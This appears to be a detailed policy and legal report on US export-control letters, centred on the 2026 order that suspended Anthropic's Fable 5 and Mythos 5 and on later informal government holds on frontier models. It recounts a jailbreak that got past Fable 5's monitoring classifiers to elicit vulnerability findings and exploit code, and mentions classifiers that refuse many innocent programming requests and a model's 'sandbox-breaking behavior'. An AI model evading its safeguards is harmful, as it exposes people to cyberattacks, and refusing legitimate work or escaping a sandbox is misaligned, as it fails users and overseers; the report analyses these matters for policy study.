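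BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, after 40 days for Cadence and 34 for Synopsys. The withdrawal took effect immediately, and Siemens restored full access for its Chinese customers within a day, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). Weeks earlier, the United States and China had reached a deal in which China would ease its curbs on critical minerals and the United States would remove some export controls. Somasekhar and Freifeld reported for Reuters that Washington had imposed the May and June restrictions after accusing China of slowing shipments of rare earths. Synopsys's public statement did not indicate that BIS had changed its view about military use.

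#### Ethane in the same dispute

BIS restricted American exports of ethane, a raw material for plastics, at about the same time. The case is well documented because the exporter, Enterprise, published so much of it. On 3 June, BIS told Enterprise that it intended to deny licences for three cargoes to China, according to the company's announcement, *BIS Issues Notice of Intent to Deny Applications for Licenses* (2025). On 25 June, a new letter from BIS allowed Enterprise to load ethane and anchor ships in foreign ports but not to deliver the cargo to a Chinese buyer. On 2 July, BIS dropped the licence requirement, more than two weeks before the denials could have become final.

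In 29 days, BIS had moved from near-refusal to partial permission and then to withdrawing the letter, without publishing anything. It also reminded Enterprise to keep records of shipments made during the restriction, so a company can still be questioned about what it did under a withdrawn letter.

### Arguments for and against letters

A letter lets BIS stop a sale on the day officials decide it is dangerous, before foreign buyers know to rush their orders. BIS can also make a published rule take effect immediately, so a letter saves time mainly in drafting. Officials can name one product made by one company in a letter, whereas a rule has to describe every product it covers in terms the whole industry can apply. This matters most when a company has just designed a product around the rules, as Nvidia did with the H20.

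Acting this quickly can create problems that the government then has to fix. In 2022 it had to exempt Nvidia's development work within days, and in June 2026 it had to exempt Anthropic's foreign employees two weeks after restricting them. A comment period, or even a few more days of drafting, might have revealed both problems.

Letters are also easy to trade away. BIS can withdraw one by sending another, with no new rule and no public explanation. In the software and ethane cases, this let the administration offer China specific concessions and deliver them in a day. But BIS had justified the software letters by finding a military risk, and if that risk was unacceptable in May, it is hard to see what made it acceptable in July. The administration's best answer is that rare earths also matter to American security, and that a government may accept one risk to reduce another. That position is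 coherent, but it means a company cannot predict how long a letter will last from the reason BIS gives for it.

Another objection is that a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a rival can keep selling a similar product. This distortion was small in the software case, because BIS wrote to all three main suppliers. It was potentially much larger in June 2026. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and calls the order to Anthropic a "standardless export letter".

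Recipients also get less protection than companies on BIS's published list of military end users. A committee from several departments, including State, Defense and Energy, decides who goes on that list, and a listed company can petition for removal. The same regulation requires no committee for a letter and gives the recipient no procedure for challenging the finding of risk. The recipient can apply for a licence, which brings in other departments, but the application faces a presumption of denial.

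BIS has a middle course for new technologies, a temporary category in the control list numbered 0Y521. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, suggest that BIS could use it for AI models of concern. BIS would have to publish the technical limits, so every developer would know which models needed a licence.

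## The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards against misuse. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair software weaknesses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one of Fable 5's main protections as a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block the model from helping with tasks that look like hacking.

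A user who got past those classifiers might gain access to some of the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for Glasswing partners. Within three days, the US government had concluded that this was possible.

### Relations before the release

The government and Anthropic already distrusted each other. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces this to a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using them on Pentagon work. A federal judge in California later ruled that the label was illegal (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*),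 but the ruling did not concern export controls.

Project Glasswing caused a second dispute. Anthropic started it in April with 12 American companies and added about 40 more in consultation with security agencies. Officials then approved its list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas. According to the Washington Post, as summarised by Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

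The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the flaw that Amazon found may better explain when the government issued the order than why it wanted one.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models. Soon after the release, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. According to their documentation, the jailbreak gave users information that could help in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic about it.

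On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call that Amazon had scheduled about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy did so that day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, he also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's rivals.

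*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) gives two accounts of the next day. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other available models could produce the same results, but this did not persuade the officials.

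Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the 90 minutes had run out. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access.

#### What Lutnick ordered

In the letter, Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that until further notice the company "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models to any destination or any foreign person. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence. He cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these models needed the restriction.

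Anthropic could in principle have applied for a licence and kept serving Americans in the meantime, but neither step was practical that evening. A BIS licence covers named parties and stated uses, whereas Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. To serve only Americans, it would have had to identify them. A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including people living in the US on work visas, so an internet address or payment card is not enough to tell who is one. With the order already in force, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

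The company announced the shutdown that evening. The public could not read the letter itself until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government then issued the order "reluctantly", as Tom's Hardware reported. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered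 export controls on latest AI models*).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday, Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It wrote that the technique amounted to asking the model to fix faults in a particular body of code. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

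On 30 June, Anthropic published more detail. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the vulnerabilities, a result Anthropic had not mentioned on 12 June. But when Anthropic tested eight other models, all of them produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic said three of the eight, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, also found all the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

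Anthropic says Fable 5 blocked such harmless work because the company had set the classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably innocent. With this "safety margin", a jailbreak can get past the classifiers and still reach only tasks that were never dangerous. Anthropic says this is what happened with Amazon's technique.

If the results are right, the order withheld little that a hostile government could not get elsewhere, including from China. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and does not explain how. A model has an easier job when someone points it to the right piece of code than when it searches a large program unaided. The results also cover only what Amazon reported, so a more determined user of the same technique might have gotten more out of Fable 5 than out of a weaker model.

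There is even less public evidence for the government's account. Officials have released neither Amazon's report nor any technical assessment of their own. At a House hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, denied that a phone call had prompted the order and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global reported. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That judgment of the original safeguards would be awkward for the government, but only Anthropic has described it.

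Part of the disagreement was about policy, and better tests would not resolve it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two ways to decide whether a model needs controls. An official can ask how much the model adds to what an adversary can already do, or only whether it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic had the better case on the first test. Hoefer takes the second seriously because nobody can recall an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. But nearly every leading model has some dangerous ability, so an official who applied the second test consistently would have had to restrict Anthropic's competitors too.

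It is also hard to judge whether Amodei refused to fix the flaw. If the 1 p.m. call was the first warning, Anthropic had 90 minutes to fix a weakness that it did not consider serious and that officials had not described in detail. If the talks began that morning, it had somewhat longer. Anthropic later trained a new classifier against the technique in under three weeks, so a fix was possible, but probably not that afternoon.

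### How the order ended

Amodei spent the weekend calling officials, and senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday. They met Commerce officials on Monday, 15 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer can meet that demand, because every current model can be jailbroken in some way. By Thursday, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal that included a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

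More than 100 cybersecurity researchers had meanwhile objected publicly that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work.

#### The letter of 26 June

Two weeks after the order, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the talks had "yielded significant progress". Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100 organisations, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick could change the list "at any time" and reserved the right to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

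The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place, so the government first restored Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. This sequence makes sense because officials could vet a list of 100 organisations, whereas anyone with an account could use Fable 5, and its protection depended entirely on the classifiers.

#### The letter of 30 June

Four days later, Lutnick wrote to Brown again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that he based the decision on a new evaluation of the risk of diversion and on commitments by the company, and that he reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke those commitments or circumstances changed. The controls had lasted 18 days. In a post on X, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve"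 Fable 5 (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), although no published rule requires government approval for a model's release.

Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also causes more refusals during ordinary programming.

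Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic restored it to some American organisations and wrote that it was still working with the government to widen access to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. The licence requirement covering those partners had already ended, so the company was seeking the government's agreement to exports that no longer legally needed it.

### What Anthropic promised

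According to Baran, Lutnick's letter of 30 June cites promises to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how Anthropic releases current and future models, and to disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Anthropic published its own list of four commitments the same day:

- **Early access.** When a new model materially advances abilities that matter for national security, designated government partners can test both the model and its safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff.
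- **Information about misuse.** Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify officials, and share its new safeguards so that the government can test them. It will send officials its threat reports before publishing them, and join a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the president's executive order of 2 June set up.
- **Resources for joint research.** Anthropic will create teams to work on the government's priorities, supply a "significant" amount of computing power, and lend its expertise in testing models.
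- **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers on voluntary security and evaluation standards for the whole industry.

Anthropic had been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and says the list reflects both that work and new proposals. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the list resulted from the order. BIS normally attaches conditions to a licence, and an exporter that breaks them breaks the law. Lutnick instead made Anthropic's promises conditions for not requiring a licence, so the penalty for breaking one is that he may send another letter.

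Anthropic also began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. The government has not published its own scale.

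### The legal grounds

Lutnick cited one regulation and one provision of ECRA. Commerce has never had to defend either in court, so the best replies to the objections below come mostly from lawyers outside the government or from the text of the rules.

#### Military intelligence

Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for "specific" exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela. But Lutnick's order applied to every foreign person, including Canadian programmers and Danish hospitals. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

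The government can reply that the rule concerns where an item may end up, and that an online account is easy to pass on. An intelligence officer in Beijing can use a subscription that someone else opened in Toronto, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check. A ban on users in the named countries would have stopped only those who admitted where they were. The risk was also plausible. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, think the models' reported hacking abilities give the risk a factual basis, although they call a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented.

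That reply supports a control reaching well beyond the named countries. It gives weaker support for a control covering everyone, because "specific" exports can hardly mean all exports. Lutnick's letter of 26 June also weakens the reply, since he took only two weeks to identify organisations, and their foreign employees, whose access he considered safe. Fable 5 is the harder case for both sides, because nobody had vetted its users.

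#### Emerging technology

Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets Commerce place "interim controls" on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An advanced hacking model is a reasonable candidate. But the same section sets out a process for identifying such technologies, which involves several agencies and public notice. The House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked whether he had followed that process and, if not, what authority he had to bypass it.

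Kessler's best answer is that Congress allowed "interim" controls, which would be of little use if officials had to finish a long public process before imposing one. That explains why the control could come before a permanent rule, but not how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became identified emerging technologies. Kessler told the House committee in July that the letter needed no sign-off from other departments, but he was talking about is-informed letters generally and did not explain why the statute's separate process for emerging technology would not apply.

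#### Whether hosted access is an export

Even if both provisions applied, Lutnick could control only exports, reexports and transfers. According to the Mayer Brown analysis on Mondaq, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so it cannot have been meant to cover systems like Fable 5.

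Companies across the industry had also relied on BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. BIS still had all three opinions on its website when Lutnick sent the letter. A customer in Paris who asks Fable 5 a question is in much the same position as one who uses an online accounting program.

Rozenshtein's argument that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology gives the government a way around the opinions, but it doesn't fit what Lutnick ordered. He restricted the models rather than their outputs, and he did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop or use. If he had wanted to control dangerous answers, he could have ordered Anthropic not to give them to foreign persons, which would have left Fable 5 available for everything else.

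Another reply is that letting a foreign rival use a model is a little like sending it abroad, if enough of the model's answers can be used to reproduce it. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way.

The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing Fable 5's answers to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. With enough effort, an engineer can work backwards from object code to source code, yet the EAR excludes object code from the rule on deemed exports. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make an answer from Fable 5 a deemed export when the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object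 code one. The comparison is strong but imperfect, because distillation is now a routine and effective way to train models.

The order had its strongest legal basis where it applied to Anthropic's own foreign engineers, some of whom work directly with the weights. Even that part departed from recent practice. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, recalled on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted most of its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because of the likely effect on business in the United States. Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to work with Mythos 5 on 26 June, but he lifted the restriction on ordinary users of Fable 5, the part of the order with the weakest legal basis, only later.

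#### The Remote Access Security Act

Critics of the order ask why the House would have passed this bill in January if BIS already had power over remote access.

The House evidently thought that BIS lacked a clear power to reach remote access, and the Mayer Brown analysis on Mondaq treats the bill as a judgment by legislators that BIS would need more authority to do so. The government can fairly answer that legislators often write a disputed power into law to end an argument, and that a bill only one chamber has passed cannot change what ECRA has meant since 2018.

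#### Free speech and published software

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the policy institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order might not survive a First Amendment challenge, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. He thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The Harvard Law Review essay raises the EAR's exclusion for published software, because Anthropic had made Fable 5 so widely available. This seems one of the weaker objections, since Anthropic had let the public use Fable 5 without publishing its weights or code, so the public had no copy to pass on.

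### The House members' questions

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions on 18 June. They asked for answers by 26 June and offered to hear classified answers in a closed meeting (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

Besides asking about Lutnick's legal authority, the members asked what the factual basis was for finding a risk of military-intelligence use, which technical evaluations he had relied on, and who had carried them out. They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. They also asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether they had shown it the evidence and given it a chance to fix the problem. They wanted to know what criteria Lutnick would use to lift the requirement or grant a licence, how long it would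 take, and who would decide. Finally, they asked whether he had sent or planned similar letters to other developers, and whether he would write a general rule.

No written reply appears to be public. Lutnick issued his first exemption on the day of the deadline, which settled the timing for about 100 organisations. Kessler came closest to answering the other questions at the July hearing. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House, pointed to CAISI when members asked who had analysed the risk, and named no test that a model has to pass.

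Kessler expected more rules on the release of frontier models, and cited the executive order of 2 June, under which developers can voluntarily show the government a model before release. Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer puts pressure on developers to take part in the voluntary scheme.

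### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

The only direct court challenge on the public record came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5 overnight. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would pull ahead while it waited, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. The company asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a temporary block on enforcement.

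MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion argued it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond ECRA. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has barred the president from restricting under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most sanctions. But Lutnick had relied on ECRA, which has no such limit.

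Legion would have faced a further obstacle, because the section of ECRA that exempts BIS from comment procedures also exempts it from the statute that people normally use to challenge agency decisions in court. Legion would probably have had to show that Lutnick had acted entirely outside his powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that he had explained his decision badly.

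No judge ruled on the dispute. Legion dropped its claims after Lutnick lifted the controls, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

Anthropic took no part in the suit. It was already fighting the Pentagon's supply chain label in court, but it treated the export order as a misunderstanding to resolve through negotiation. On the day Legion sued, Anthropic referred reporters to a statement thanking the administration. This was a sensible commercial choice for a company that had two products offline and was preparing a stock market listing, but it meant that the party with the most at stake and the most knowledge of the technology never put its objections to the order before a judge.

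### What the episode settled and what it left open

Under the letter of 30 June, Anthropic needs no licence to offer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 abroad, but the law behind the order remains almost entirely unsettled. Commerce has not withdrawn its claim that a foreigner who uses a hosted model has received an export, and has not published a rule that adopts it. Companies that sell access to powerful models still have to plan around both the old advisory opinions and Lutnick's letter, which contradict each other.

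It is also unclear which abilities would lead BIS to restrict a model, and whether a developer can avoid a letter by showing that weaker models can do the same thing. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked the reported technique and made its promises to the government, so another developer cannot tell whether blocking the technique would have been enough.

The courts may not settle these questions soon. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and a government that can end a restriction by letter can usually do so before a judge rules. A developer that wanted a ruling would have to keep its model offline during the case, or continue serving foreign users and risk criminal penalties.

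## Informal holds: requests, delays and quiet refusals

A government can also stop supply without giving an order or formally refusing anything. Officials can ask a company to postpone a release, leave its licence applications undecided, or tell domestic buyers not to purchase a foreign product.

An exporter can challenge a refused licence, but an informal hold, such as a phone call from the White House asking a developer to wait, leaves no document to challenge and has no expiry date. If the developer agrees, officials can say it chose to wait, and a judge would have trouble finding a government decision to review.

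### Why companies agree

Officials can fall back on formal controls if a company refuses a request. Anthropic declined a request to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, and Lutnick's letter arrived the same day. The law firm HSF Kramer concludes that developers take a significant risk if they skip the government's "voluntary" review of new models, because officials could impose export controls at the last minute. The firm also noticed that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, a company could obey a similar order without cutting off every customer.

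Developers also sell to the government. On 5 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The directive did not concern release dates, but it showed how much business a developer could lose in a dispute with the administration.

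Cooperation can also save time. Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with the Commerce Department since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in June that delaying a model at the government's request was the best way to release it widely as soon as possible, according to The Information.

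### The voluntary review of new models

President Trump set up the review in an executive order on 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Officials had argued for weeks over how strict to make it, and Chatham House writes that they reportedly cut the review period from 90 days to 30 after lobbying.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a scheme in which a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may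 have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

The order also states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. This gives agencies no new power, but a separate clause preserves their existing legal powers, so the text is narrower than the bar on mandatory licensing that a White House official later described. BIS could still require a licence under ECRA, and did so ten days later. The order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if the review ran past 30 days.

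#### A finished framework that nobody outside could read

On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order had classified the hacking test but not the framework. An official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would broadcast them.

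Officials went through the document with invited companies the next day. Sources told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies conduct the review. The sources could not say whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner.

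The framework leaves out open-weight models, which is hard to justify on security grounds. A developer can switch off a hosted model but cannot recall downloaded weights, so a review before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one. The government may have judged that the best open models were not yet capable enough to worry about, or that delays would hurt American open models in their competition with Chinese ones.

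Companies that officials did not invite had no way to learn the terms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those at the meeting and reports that the attendees agreed to the arrangement. Semafor reported concern in the industry that other companies would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

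### GPT-5.6: a release in two stages

The government had tried this kind of review on OpenAI before the framework existed. In late June, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

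A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the order to Anthropic. Altman spoke to Lutnick on 24 June. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI began the preview on 26 June, the day Lutnick let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. It gave access to 20 partners, and Altman wrote in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI said publicly that it was limiting the preview at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. It said this should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, developers and businesses.

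CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then examined the model further, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that all three versions would go on public sale on 9 July. The hold lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had predicted.

A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. A White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official was probably right about the law, since no statute requires a developer to get permission to sell a new model to Americans. But the denial is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo. If officials were approving individual customers, OpenAI would have had to ask them before adding a twenty-first or ignore them, having just seen what happened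 to Anthropic.

The hold disrupted OpenAI less than the June order disrupted Anthropic. No OpenAI customers lost a product they were already using, and the company's 20 partners could start work. Anthropic had to withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people three days after launch. A request before release is therefore much easier for a company to accept, which is a good argument for reviewing models early.

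The request also covered more people than an export control can. BIS can restrict exports and releases to foreign persons, but it has no similar power to stop an American company from selling a hosted model to American citizens. OpenAI withheld GPT-5.6 from nearly everyone, including Americans, because two White House offices asked it to.

Hiru News noted that the request to OpenAI had come from the White House and the order to Anthropic from Commerce, and that developers did not know which agency was in charge. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, from July the government also had to explicitly approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak. Officials still described participation as voluntary.

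### Keeping models from Britain's testers

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5, without first letting the institute test it.

British officials noticed at once. They worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which summarised a Financial Times report. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, retelling the same story, reported that some officials suspected Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model but could not confirm it, and that Anthropic declined to comment.

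Politico confirmed the suspicion later that month, reporting that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. According to Mint, a senior American official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems first and had followed this policy with every new frontier model.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. This may be consistent with the official's account, because the request was for American testing to come first, and OpenAI may have shared Astra with the British after the Americans had finished. But an outsider could not have worked out the policy from the companies' actions, since one British test went ahead and another did not.

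The United States has a reasonable case for testing a new model before its allies do. If the model can find weaknesses in American government networks, officials need time to fix them, and each additional organisation with early access could leak the model or the findings. The case is weaker for Britain, a close intelligence ally whose testers are among the most experienced in the world. Britain also has networks to fix, and a delay gives its testers less time to find faults that the Americans missed.

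#### The leak and the reversal

The story came out while the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was in New York for the UN General Assembly, presenting Britain as an "honest broker" between countries on AI. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The British government played down the effect and said the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

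About three weeks later, the US government reversed its request. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the change in a speech the next day. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, and the Telegraph wrote that Narayan had personally lobbied for the change. The White House did not immediately comment.

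The reversal seems to have worked at least once. The institute tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him telling Bloomberg that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Washington had published neither the request nor its withdrawal, so Britain has no text to cite if Washington makes the request again.

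### Mythos 5.1 and American customers

Other foreign bodies besides the institute also lacked Mythos 5.1. Earlier in the year Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. When it released Mythos 5.1, it gave access only to some US organisations and said it was coordinating with the US government to add partners at home and abroad, according to tbreak. Commerce had lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 two months earlier, and no such requirement for Mythos 5.1 is public.

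How much a foreign security team loses in this situation depends on the safeguards in the models it can still use. Anthropic tested the effect of safeguards on another of its models, Claude Opus 5.5, using simulated hacking operations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards for ordinary customers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the permissions Anthropic gives to professional testers who simulate attacks, none were blocked and the model completed 34. The same article reports that Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified weaknesses in their systems between April and July. A foreign bank or hospital without access would have to find its weaknesses some other way, while attackers might use whatever tools they could get.

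On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to applications from security teams. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three levels of access, all including the model. Companies defending their own systems can apply for the lowest level and expect an answer within days. Professional testers may wait a few weeks for the middle level. The highest level is for organisations that test power grids, telecommunications networks, payment systems and similar targets, and Anthropic reviews those applicants together with the US government. Glasswing members move to the highest level without a new review for the models they already use.

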